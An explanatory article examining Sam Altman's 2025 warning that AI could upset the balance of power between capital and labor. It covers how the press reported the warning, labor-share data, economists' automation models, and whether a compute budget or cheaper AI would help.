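# Sam Altman's warning about the balance of power between capital and labor

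## What Altman wrote in February 2025, and how to read it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On February 9, 2025, he published *Three Observations*, a short essay about the economics of artificial intelligence, on his personal blog. Near the end he wrote that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up", and that early intervention might be necessary. In the next sentence he said it might help to give everyone on Earth an allowance of AI use, which he called a "compute budget", or simply to make AI very cheap. Several news reports carried the warning and left out some or all of what followed it.

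Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. When the essay was published, the company was trying to become a for-profit business and was in talks to raise $40 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported that day. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Altman's essay opens with this mission, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* repeats it. Altman conceded that the term AGI is weakly defined, and used it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

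Capital means productive assets such as machines, data centers, software and company shares, and by extension the people who own them. Labor means human work and the people who live mainly by selling it. Economists track the split between the two with the labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell define this share by dividing the total value of goods and services sold into a part that goes to labor and a remainder that goes mainly to owners of capital.

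Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and it comes from data centers, which are capital. If a data center starts doing work that a company used to pay a person to do, some of the money that went to wages goes to the owners of the data center and the software, and some goes to customers as lower prices. People who argue about Altman's line mostly disagree about how large each share is.

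### The three observations

The essay takes its title from three claims. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, so steady progress requires spending that keeps multiplying. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that people use far more of it as the price drops. The third is that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence is "super-exponential", so Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

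Altman doesn't spell out how his first and third claims combine, but the algebra is short. If R is resources and I is intelligence, the first claim is I = log R. If value V grew only exponentially with intelligence, say V = exp(kI), then V = Rᵏ, and with k = 1, doubling the spending would double the value. Super-exponential growth eventually exceeds every such power of R. On any smooth version of the curve, doubling the spending therefore more than doubles the value past some point, and the multiple keeps rising. Altman offers no data for the third claim, so this describes what he believes rather than a finding. If he is right, the largest returns go to whoever can afford the most compute.

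The second observation is more reassuring. If the price of AI really falls tenfold a year, ordinary users will fairly soon be able to afford abilities that only a rich company can pay for today. Altman never links his observations to his warning and his remedies, but the natural reading is that his worry about capital comes from the first and third observations, and his hope that cheap AI will resolve it comes from the second.

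Between the observations and the warning, Altman describes AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. His example is a software agent that can eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, with plenty of human supervision. He then asks the reader to imagine a thousand or a million of these agents in every field of knowledge work. The essay gives no fuller explanation of how AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labor, and this passage doesn't mention wages or layoffs. He says people will find new things to do, which may not look much like today's jobs.

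The surrounding pages are mostly optimistic. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that hardly anyone thinks about transistor companies any more. He expects many goods to become dramatically cheaper, while the prices of luxury goods and a few limited resources like land may rise even more dramatically. More expensive land would be bad for people who own none and live by their work, but he doesn't discuss this. He calls it critical that the benefits of AI spread broadly. He writes that technology has tended to improve health and prosperity on average and over the long run, but that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined" and getting it right may take new ideas. He then raises the balance of power between capital and labor as a particular case of this problem.

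### Clause by clause

"Balance of power" is broader than the split of income. Workers have power because employers need them, and they can quit, strike or bargain. Governments that depend on taxing wages also have reason to keep them employed. The labor share only partly reflects this power. It could hold steady for years while workers lost leverage, or fall for reasons that have little to do with leverage. Altman doesn't define the balance or say how to measure it, so income figures can test his warning only indirectly.

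Altman describes a risk when he writes "could easily get messed up", and he softens it further by opening the sentence with "it does seem like". "Easily" suggests that it wouldn't take much, but he gives no probability or date. He also doesn't say which side would gain power, though he clearly doesn't mean that workers will become too strong.

The second half, that this "may require early intervention", doesn't specify who would intervene or how. In most writing about economic policy, intervention means government action, but Altman's next sentence is about ideas that "we" are open to, and a company can do one of them, cutting the price of AI, without any government. "Early" is the more informative word, since it implies acting before the damage is plain. But Altman sets no threshold, so readers can't tell from the essay whether the time for early intervention has arrived or already passed.

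Altman says he is "open to strange-sounding ideas like" a compute budget, which is much weaker than proposing one. He mentions the budget only as an example, and doesn't say who would pay for it, how large it would be, or whether people could sell their share. (He had floated a similar scheme in 2024 under the name universal basic compute.) But he can also see "a lot of ways" in which relentlessly driving down the cost of intelligence "has the desired effect". If anything, his wording favors this second option, which he mentions last and thinks could work in many ways. As a seller of AI, OpenAI would want to do this anyway. That doesn't make it wrong, but a reader who sees only the compute budget will think Altman floated something more costly to his own company than he did.

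"The desired effect" is the vaguest phrase in the passage. If Altman means that everyone can use a lot of AI, making it cheap would achieve that almost by definition. If he means a restored balance of power between capital and labor, he needs an argument and gives none, since everyone could have some cheap AI while a few owners have vastly more. He goes on to say that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone in 2025, which is a hope about access to AI rather than the balance of power.

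It is also unclear who "we" refers to. Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, remarked that the piece was apparently a personal blog post but read a bit like an official OpenAI one. The essay's contents suggest that "we" means the company. It opens with OpenAI's mission, thanks three OpenAI staff members for reviewing drafts, and includes a footnote in which Altman assures Microsoft that the definition of AGI changes nothing in their contractual relationship. It seems fair to treat the line as the chief executive's view of where his company's thinking stood, though calling it OpenAI policy would go too far.

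### The same worry in 2021 and 2026

Four years earlier, Altman had made the point without hedges in *Moore's Law for Everything*: "Even more power will shift from labor to capital" (Altman, 2021). The words "even more" imply that the shift was already under way. He wrote that most people will end up worse off if public policy doesn't adapt, but he put no such condition on the shift itself. He explained the shift by arguing that the price of many kinds of labor falls toward zero once powerful AI joins the workforce.

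The 2021 essay also called for public policy to give every citizen a stake through taxes on companies and land. Altman wrote that people can afford a good life either by having more money or by facing lower prices, and he warned that redistribution alone won't work if the cost of things like housing and healthcare keeps soaring. So in 2021 he wanted both redistribution and falling prices, but by 2025 he thought cheap AI might be enough by itself. This change of position is easy to miss if one compares only the sentences about capital and labor.

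He returned to the subject on March 11, 2026, at a Washington conference on roads, power and data centers. BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026) describes the event, which the asset manager hosted with its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners. According to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he had been musing about a world in which quality of life keeps rising while GDP, as economists now measure it, falls. The interviewer then asked whether people were thinking about "these challenges and issues" in the right way. Altman answered that they were starting to, but that if there were an easy consensus answer, it would already have been put to use, "so I don't think anyone knows what to do."

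He turned to capital and labor only after that. Borrowing a remark he had seen online, he said that societies have had centuries to learn how to manage scarcity, and that little of what they learned helps with managing abundance. In his view, capitalism has also relied on "somewhat of a power balance" between capital and labor, and if people in many of today's jobs struggle to "outwork a GPU, then that changes." (A GPU is the kind of chip that fills AI data centers.) He said he had a list of about ten such things, all changing at once. He added that he was not a long-term "jobs doomer", but that the next few years would be a painful adjustment.

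Earlier in the same talk he had argued for the part of his 2025 sentence about cheap AI. He wanted intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", an old energy-industry slogan that he admitted hadn't quite worked out. If there isn't enough compute, he said, either the price rises and the rich get it, or society decides centrally who gets what, which he thinks almost always goes badly. In his view, the best course is to flood the market. The same objection would apply to a compute budget that shared out scarce compute, though he wasn't discussing one at that point.

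Across the three statements, Altman was most certain in 2021 that power would shift and most guarded in 2025. In 2026 he made the shift conditional, though he clearly thought the condition might be met, since he went on to forecast the painful adjustment without any "if". He has also become steadily less confident about what to do. He had a worked-out plan in 2021 and two loosely sketched options in 2025, and by 2026 he thought nobody had the answer to the broader upheaval that includes this shift. The 2025 line is therefore not evidence that he only recently recognized the problem.

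### How the press reported it

That history also makes "admits", a word headline writers have liked, a poor fit. Tangermann covered the essay for the technology site Futurism in *AI Likely to Increase Inequality, Sam Altman Admits*. The word suggests that Altman would rather have kept the claim quiet, but he had built a whole policy essay on the stronger claim in 2021. The headline also changes his meaning by replacing "could easily" with "likely". The article itself does quote the warning in full and give both remedies.

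The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says human-level intelligence is coming* went further. Its headline continues "and it won't be fair", and the article says the benefits of AGI will definitely not reach people equally. It quotes Altman's expectation that the impact will be "uneven", but in that passage he is comparing industries that will change little with sciences that will speed up, not rich people with poor people. The article leaves out both remedies.

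Other outlets reported the compute budget without mentioning that Altman, in the same sentence, offered cheap AI as an alternative answer to the imbalance. SiliconANGLE presented the budget as part of OpenAI's plan for spreading the benefits of AGI, and The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* said Altman proposed it. The Decoder's criticism of the essay is sounder than its paraphrase. It argued that ideas run into political, economic and cultural institutions, and that inequalities of power can persist even when nearly everyone has access to enormous intellectual capacity. It compared Altman unfavorably with Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, whose October 2024 essay discussed basic income and a reorganization of the economy.

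The most accurate early reading was probably a podcast episode, AI Daily Brief's *Insights from Sam Altman's AGI Blog Post*. The host read out both sentences, called the first a "specific warning, vague though it is", and concluded that the essay had no real policy ideas apart from the tentatively suggested compute budget. He also repeated a complaint by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that the labs offer no clear vision of the world they are building and leave policymakers to decide what to do with it. The complaint is fair here, because Altman calls for early intervention without saying who should carry it out.

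The boldest paraphrase came a year later, in a Fortune article published the day after the BlackRock summit. The headline of *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that, by Altman's account, nobody knows what to do about it. Altman said that the balance changes *if* people find it hard to outwork a GPU. The article quotes the "if", but it moves "I don't think anyone knows what to do" to after the remark about labor and capital, so that an answer about a whole range of upheavals reads as an admission about this one. Lichtenberg also dates the "jobs doomer" line to the previous December. Altman may have used it then, but he also said it on stage in March, moments after the remark in the headline, and readers of the article don't learn that he qualified the remark this way.

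Wilkins repeated the errors in *Sam Altman Admits That AI Is Disrupting the Basic Fabric of Capitalism*, a Futurism article based on Fortune's account. He ran the two remarks together in the reversed order, inside a single pair of quotation marks. He also called Altman's concern "purely cosmetic", citing as support the line about AI too cheap to meter, which he said Altman delivered "later" in the appearance. In Rev's transcript, that line comes about twenty-five minutes earlier. Whether the concern is cosmetic depends on what OpenAI has proposed and done, not on the order of the conversation. Fortune's headline gets the direction of the change right but reports it as happening now, whereas Altman described a change that he thinks may well come.

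## How to test whether AI is shifting the balance from labor to capital

Altman didn't define the balance, so at least four things could count as evidence that it has shifted: the labor share, wages, the number of jobs, and workers' power over employers and governments. These don't have to move together. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hours worked in US nonfarm businesses rose 0.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and real hourly pay fell 0.1%. But output per hour rose 2.2%, and the labor share fell to its lowest level since the series began in 1947.

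Wages, the number of jobs, output per worker and the labor share can move in different directions. Wages can rise while the labor share falls, if output grows faster than wages. The number of jobs can hold steady while wages drop, because most people need to work and will take less pay if employers want fewer workers. Jobs can disappear while output per worker rises. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them.

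Power is probably the closest of the four to Altman's wording, but it is the hardest to measure and has the least data. Most of the economic argument is about the labor share.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often start with a model economy that has only two ingredients, capital K and labor L. Output is Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a is the weight on capital and ρ sets how easily one ingredient can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). If markets are competitive, so that capital and labor each earn what their last unit adds to output, then

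capital income / labor income = (a/(1−a)) · (K/L)^ρ

Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income relative to labor's when the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, which makes ρ positive. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and labor's share rises instead, because workers become the scarce input.

Suppose a = 0.4 and K = L = 1, so that labor starts with 60% of income. Capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and (K/L)^ρ is 10. Capital income is then 6.7 times labor income, which leaves labor with about 13% of the total. At an elasticity of 2/3, ρ is −0.5 and (K/L)^ρ is 0.1, so labor ends up with about 94%.

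| | At the start | Capital × 100, elasticity 2 | Capital × 100, elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 13% | 94% |
| Output | 1 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Wage, as a multiple of the start | 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Total capital income, as a multiple of the start | 1 | 46 | 0.38 |

Wages rise more in the economy where the labor share collapses, to 4.6 times their old level, compared with 3.8 times in the economy where labor receives nearly all the income. For someone who mainly cares what a wage can buy, the falling labor share is no disaster. But the owners of capital in that economy now have 46 times their old income, and they can outbid workers for anything that doesn't become more plentiful, such as land or political attention. A person can reasonably think that workers are better off in this economy and that the balance of power is badly skewed toward capital.

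The model assumes a fixed number of identical workers, all employed, so we can't use it to study employment or which workers gain. It also leaves out bargaining. Adding capital never lowers the wage in this model, so anyone who expects wages to fall must have some other change in mind. That change is usually automation that lets capital do tasks only people could do before, which amounts to raising a. With K = L = 1, output is 1 whatever a is, and raising a from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the wage by a third. AI could plausibly both add capital and widen the range of tasks capital can do, and the wage would then depend on which effect is larger.

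### What economists expect from full automation

Phil Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, that full automation would probably make the future extremely unequal. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) restates the reasoning. If machines can do everything people can, and there are more machines than people, the machines' owners will earn more than workers do, just as the world's non-Italians earn more than its Italians. He adds that in every canonical model of automation and growth, labor's share of income falls toward zero once automation goes far enough. He thinks wages may well rise anyway, because people will keep a comparative advantage in something unless machines beat them at every task by the same proportion.

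Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, is more pessimistic about wages. Tawil quotes his view that, if the quest for AGI succeeds, labor may become "optional for the economy". Korinek argues that since the Industrial Revolution, people have been able to build machines much faster than the population could grow, so workers were relatively scarce and their pay rose. If AI and robots let companies reproduce labor, competition will pull the wage for each job toward the cost of the machine that does it. In one of his simulations, wages rise until machines do around 80% of tasks, and then plummet. The threshold depends on the parameters he chose, but the pattern is relevant to Altman's call for *early* intervention because people watching wages rise would not see the fall coming.

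Trammell's essay is mainly about whether demand for human work could preserve the labor share. He calls some goods "human-intrinsic", such as a concert, because part of their appeal is that people provide them. He deliberately chooses an example that looks bad for labor, in which a consumer's satisfaction from capital K and labor L is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)). Capital can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and labor at most one. Even so, if the amount of labor stays fixed while capital grows without limit, the labor share rises toward 100%, because extra machine-made goods add so little satisfaction that their price falls faster than their quantity grows. With L = 1, labor gets 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

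Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, for three main reasons. First, labor won't be the only thing that stays scarce, since natural resources and patented goods will too. Second, people may never tire of buying some other things, such as extra years of life, or military strength, which matters relative to a rival's. Third, enjoying human work takes time. Someone who prefers a driverless car won't take a ride with a human driver even if it's free, and as machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at a human concert means giving up more. Wages in the entire US arts, entertainment and recreation sector are currently less than 0.6% of GDP. Trammell also points out that a few star performers could keep the labor share up while typical wages shrank as a fraction of GDP, which would do little to preserve the balance of power.

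The economist Garett Jones has suggested two routes to the opposite result, a *capital* share of zero. *The wisdom of Garett Jones*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces them and calls them a thought experiment rather than a prediction. In the first, capital and labor stay close to perfect complements for as long as the economy serves humans, so a vast increase in capital shrinks its share to nothing. This is the right-hand column of the table taken to its limit. In the second, AGI in effect replicates free human workers, and capital becomes so abundant that it has no price, like air. People who live on wages would still lose in this case, because work that is a perfect substitute for something free is worth nothing either, and the income goes to whoever owns whatever is still scarce. Jones's cases do show that plentiful capital doesn't imply a larger capital share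 without an assumption about substitution. The blog concludes that it is premature to expect a labor share near zero, which seems right as a statement about confidence, though the argument doesn't make a large fall unlikely.

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, doubts that AI will soon be able to do so much. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says he expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output from given amounts of capital and labor) by about 0.55% over ten years. He thinks companies will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. Huge gains would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. Some of the evidence on capabilities counts against him. Tawil reports an OpenAI test on tasks that take professionals about seven hours on average, in which expert judges rated a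 March 2026 model's answers as equal to or better than the human answers 83% of the time. But the tasks in such tests are well defined, and Acemoglu argues that most of the economy's work isn't. His 5% is also a guess about how many tasks will be profitable to automate, and that share can stay low for a while after the technology is good enough.

None of these economists was replying to Altman's sentence, and direct replies from economists appear to be few. Tawil comes closest, listing Altman with Korinek and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor within about a decade and new jobs to appear too slowly. The label fits Altman's forecast of a painful few years better than it fits his belief that people will find new things to do. Trammell and Patel address his worry most directly, because they care about the labor share largely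 for its effect on the concentration of influence. But their premise is a survey forecast by AI researchers that labor will be fully automated soon after 2100, whereas Altman was writing about the next ten years. Acemoglu disagrees with Altman about the speed of change, but he too wants people to talk about AI's "displacement and unequalizing roles" and about corporate power.

### What the labor share figures show

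American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income generated by production in the country. This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of it. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) put their share at 51.4% a year earlier and 58% in 1980. The share fell 6.6 points in 45 years and then 1.8 points in one, though later revisions may have changed the 51.4% figure.

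The other half of income doesn't all go to the owners of capital, as the Tax Foundation, a think tank, has pointed out. It includes self-employed people's earnings and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics handles self-employment by assuming that proprietors earn as much per hour as employees, and it counts only businesses, leaving out government, nonprofits and households. Its revised figures (2026) put the labor share at 52.8% in the second quarter. This differs from the income figure because the two measures define the labor share differently, but both have been falling.

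Neither series shows why the labor share changes. The labor share is hourly pay divided by the value of what an hour of work produces, so it falls whenever productivity and prices together grow faster than pay. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, one would expect productivity growth to account for much of the fall. It accounted for little in the second quarter of 2026, when business productivity rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, hourly pay at 2.6% and the price of business output at 7.1%, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics release. That quarter's drop looks much more like the result of a burst of inflation that pay didn't match than the result of automation.

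The labor share had already fallen in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) examines whether the drop since the pandemic is new or continues a trend. The labor share tends to move with the business cycle, and it changes when activity shifts between sectors with different labor shares. The paper finds that both patterns are similar to those of earlier periods. This doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, but most of the decline so far can be explained without it.

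A better test would compare industries that use AI heavily with those that don't. The economist Ernie Tedeschi has done this for productivity, as Noah Smith summarizes on his economics blog Noahpinion. Industries that report more AI use have had somewhat faster productivity growth, but they were already ahead in 2016–2019, before generative AI existed. Once Tedeschi removes that earlier trend, the relationship falls to about zero. He attributes the recent acceleration in US productivity to companies running existing factories and servers harder during the AI investment boom. If that's right, the boom could be sending more income to capital before AI replaces many people. The comparison covers productivity rather than the labor share, so it can't rule out an effect on how firms divide their income between labor and capital.

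### How much of the decline is a matter of measurement

Part of the long decline in labor's share of income may only reflect how business owners report their pay. Many American business owners run S corporations, whose profits pass to the owners' personal tax returns. An owner who works at the firm can avoid a 3.8% tax by taking her earnings as profit instead of salary. The national accounts then record her pay as capital income. A 1986 tax reform made this arrangement much more attractive.

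In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick tried to undo the relabeling by reassigning business activity to the legal form it would have taken before the reform. They found that relabeling accounted for one third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the correction reduces the drop from about 5 percentage points to 3.4.

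Zidar and Zwick have since made a similar case about employees paid partly in shares, because the statistics don't record much of that pay as labor income. According to Noahpinion, if researchers find about $200 billion of this missing pay, it would explain another third of the decline since the late 1970s. If both estimates are right and don't overlap, a third of the decline remains unexplained.

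The tax correction stops in 2017, so it can't show much about AI. It makes the long decline less alarming, but owners would have had to relabel their pay very quickly to produce a drop of nearly two points in the past year. Stock pay is a likelier contributor, given how much AI companies offer their best engineers. Stock pay also blurs Altman's distinction between labor and capital. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) repeats the term "human capitalists" for employees who earn a wage and own part of the firm. An engineer with a large block of shares can gain from the same automation that eliminates a colleague's job.

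### Jobs for young workers

Employment records get closer to AI itself, because researchers can compare people in jobs that AI can do with people in jobs that it can't. The best-known study of this kind is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. Tawil describes its November 2025 version. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% in relative terms since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while employment of older workers and of people in unexposed occupations hadn't changed. In August 2026 the same three economists put the gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*

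A general recession would hit exposed and unexposed jobs alike, so comparing them filters out many other causes that the labor share can't. But software and customer service jobs are among those most exposed to AI, and companies could have cut junior hiring there for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic. A Statistics Canada study gives this doubt some support. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), the agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young people had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. The studies cover different countries, and hiring isn't the same as employment, so both could be right.

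Even if AI explains the whole American gap, the lost jobs would barely move the labor share, because workers in their early twenties earn a small part of the national wage bill. Losing those jobs may affect bargaining power more, since a company that no longer needs many juniors can be choosier and offer less. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reported that labor's bargaining position has worsened markedly since the pandemic, when employers were scrambling for staff. That decline began before most companies had AI that could replace people. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare how often people quit, or the raises they get when they change jobs, between exposed and unexposed occupations.

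## Whether a compute budget or cheaper AI would restore the balance

*Three Observations* mentions the compute budget in half a sentence, and the only details come from two podcasts. Altman floated the idea in May 2024 on the technology and investing podcast All-In. According to All-In Podcast's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he had been thinking about universal basic income since 2016 and now wondered if "universal basic compute" might be better. Everyone would get a slice of the computing power of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He stressed that people would get a slice of productivity, not dollars.

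He put numbers on the idea in July 2025, talking to the comedian Theo Von. In the transcript of This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), he supposes that the world can generate 20 quintillion tokens a year. (A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and AI companies measure and price use in tokens.) Twelve quintillion would go to the ordinary market, and the other eight would be split equally among the world's 8 billion people. In his words, "everybody gets 1 trillion tokens". People could sell their tokens or pool them for something like an art project. Altman said he was making the number up, and that the idea was crazy and maybe bad.

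The division is off by a factor of a thousand. Eight quintillion tokens (8 × 10¹⁸) divided among 8 billion people is a billion each, and a trillion each would take 8 sextillion. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes Altman saying that the company's heaviest user gets through about 100 billion tokens a month. At that rate, a billion tokens would last about seven hours, whereas a trillion tokens a year would let everyone on Earth use AI almost as heavily as that person does.

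### What an allowance would be worth

A dollar per million tokens is a realistic starting price. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that one index of token prices fell from $2.07 in late May to just under $1 in October 2026. For illustration, suppose the price keeps falling tenfold a year, the rate Altman gives in his essay.

| Resale value of one person's yearly allowance | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
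|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens (Altman's figure) | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 billion tokens (the correct division) | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| A fixed share of capacity, if total use grows tenfold a year | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A fixed share of capacity, if total use triples every year | $1,000 | $300 | $90 | $27 |

So if the budget is a fixed number of tokens, Altman's other remedy, cheap AI, destroys its resale value. Someone who sold a billion tokens every year would collect about $1,111 over a lifetime. The tokens would be just as useful, and probably more so as models improved, but a person who has lost a job can't pay rent with them. A share of capacity, by contrast, is worth a share of everything the world spends on AI, so it keeps its value as long as use grows as fast as the price falls.

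Altman never settles whether he means a fixed number of tokens or a share of computing capacity. On Von's show he divides up a number of tokens, then says that everyone gets a slice of the world's AI capacity. The choice would have mattered a good deal this year. Token prices have plunged while the price of renting GPUs has risen, according to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. People with a fixed stock of tokens to sell would have lost money, while people with a claim on GPU time would have gained.

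The value of a token also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* gives the price of a million input tokens as $0.20 for a model called GPT-5.6 Luna and $2 for the larger GPT-5.6 Terra. A billion input tokens would therefore cost $200 on Luna or $2,000 on Terra, so whoever chooses the model largely decides what the budget is worth.

Altman would let people sell their tokens, which helps anyone who needs cash more than AI. But if most people sell to large companies, the scheme becomes an indirect cash payment, and the companies still end up with the compute.

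Someone would also have to pay for the tokens, and at a dollar per million, 8 quintillion would cost $8 trillion a year. That is ten times what the largest US cloud companies are on track to spend this year on data centers and other capital, according to the Goldman Sachs figure that Phillips quotes. The bill would shrink as token prices fell, but so would the tokens' resale value. If governments made AI companies give away two fifths of their output, the companies would presumably charge more for the rest or build less.

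Tokens also come with conditions that cash doesn't, because whoever runs the machines can forbid some uses, close accounts and retire models. Altman told Von that he had become less keen on just paying everyone a dividend because people need agency, a say in where things go. Tokens give people something to do, but they don't give anyone a vote on how a company or a data center is run. He also said that he would personally want an ownership share in whatever AI creates, something that compounds over time, but a yearly batch of tokens doesn't compound.

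### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Altman's evidence for the tenfold fall is that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices fell far less. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $60 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). DailyAI's *OpenAI releases “GPT-4o mini,” a high-performance, super-low cost-model* (2024) gives $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, a sixfold drop for input and a fourfold drop for output.

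His number fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists it at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, which are 200-fold and 100-fold drops. Altman probably had this model in mind. The mistake doesn't invalidate his argument, because OpenAI said that people preferred the smaller model's chat answers to GPT-4's. The price of roughly GPT-4-level chat therefore did fall sharply.

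More systematic measurements mostly support him. The research group Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that this cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a hard science exam in January 2025. By mid-2026, Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a somewhat slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

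*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the main dissent, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. After an adjustment for quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and token use grew faster than token prices fell. The quality-adjusted estimate is shaky, since it changes by two thirds when Zhu drops tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. But even if that whole change went in Altman's favor, prices would be falling by less than a factor of four a year.

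These results can probably all be right, because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale. A buyer who is happy with last year's abilities and keeps switching to the cheapest supplier sees something like Altman's tenfold fall. But a worker or a small firm would have to keep up with buyers who always want the best model, and those buyers may see no saving at all.

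Cheaper tokens haven't reliably meant smaller bills. In mid-2026 Altman said customers were telling him they had spent their whole annual AI budget in the first quarter (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge...'*). But by the autumn, data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showed that business spending on tokens had been flat for two months while use kept climbing. One reason is that firms have stopped paying for the best model when they don't need it. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, says mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability for a sixth of the cost.

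### Who gains when AI is cheap

A lower price for AI benefits everyone who uses it, including employers. Suppose a company pays someone $60,000 a year for work that an AI system could do with 100 billion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, the AI costs $100,000, so the job is safe. If the price falls tenfold, the AI costs $10,000, and the company has a strong reason to replace the worker or offer her much less. The same price fall also gives her a capable assistant and cheaper goods to buy. Whether she comes out ahead depends mostly on whether she can sell work that AI can't do by itself.

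The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) make this point more generally in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of policies for an automated economy. They expect, as Korinek does, that machines will set the wage for work that AI can fully automate, but they think people whose tasks are essential and hard to automate will probably see their pay rise significantly. Cheap AI would then widen the gaps among workers as well as between workers and owners.

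Some owners of capital lose too. Phillips attributes part of this year's fall in token prices to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that selling AI now costs more than it brings in. But much of what the sellers lose goes to the businesses that buy AI, which also belong to owners of capital. Workers get some of it when competition forces those businesses to cut prices.

Very cheap AI also leaves less profit to tax. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be before a government could pay for transfers worth 11% of GDP out of AI income. AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive at automated tasks as earlier automation was if the government captures about 15% of that income, or 3.2 times if it captures a third. Nayebi also finds that opening up a concentrated AI market may be fairer but can shrink the profits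 available for sharing. A government that hopes to fund transfers from AI companies' profits should therefore be wary of also counting on Altman's price cuts.

### The case for spreading ownership

Growiec and colleagues start from a simple model in which output needs physical capital and thinking: Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). K is physical capital, including the computers that run AI and the robots it controls. H is human thinking, and AI is the thinking that software does. Physical capital and thinking are complements, so a lot of one is of little use without the other. The labor share depends on how well AI can replace human thinking.

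If AI remains a tool that people have to operate, human thinking stays scarce and labor keeps a stable share of income. If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, people move into the remaining ones. Inequality may rise for a long time, but the labor share eventually settles at the level it would have reached if AI had remained a tool. If AI can do every essential task, the labor share falls to zero and all income goes to physical capital.

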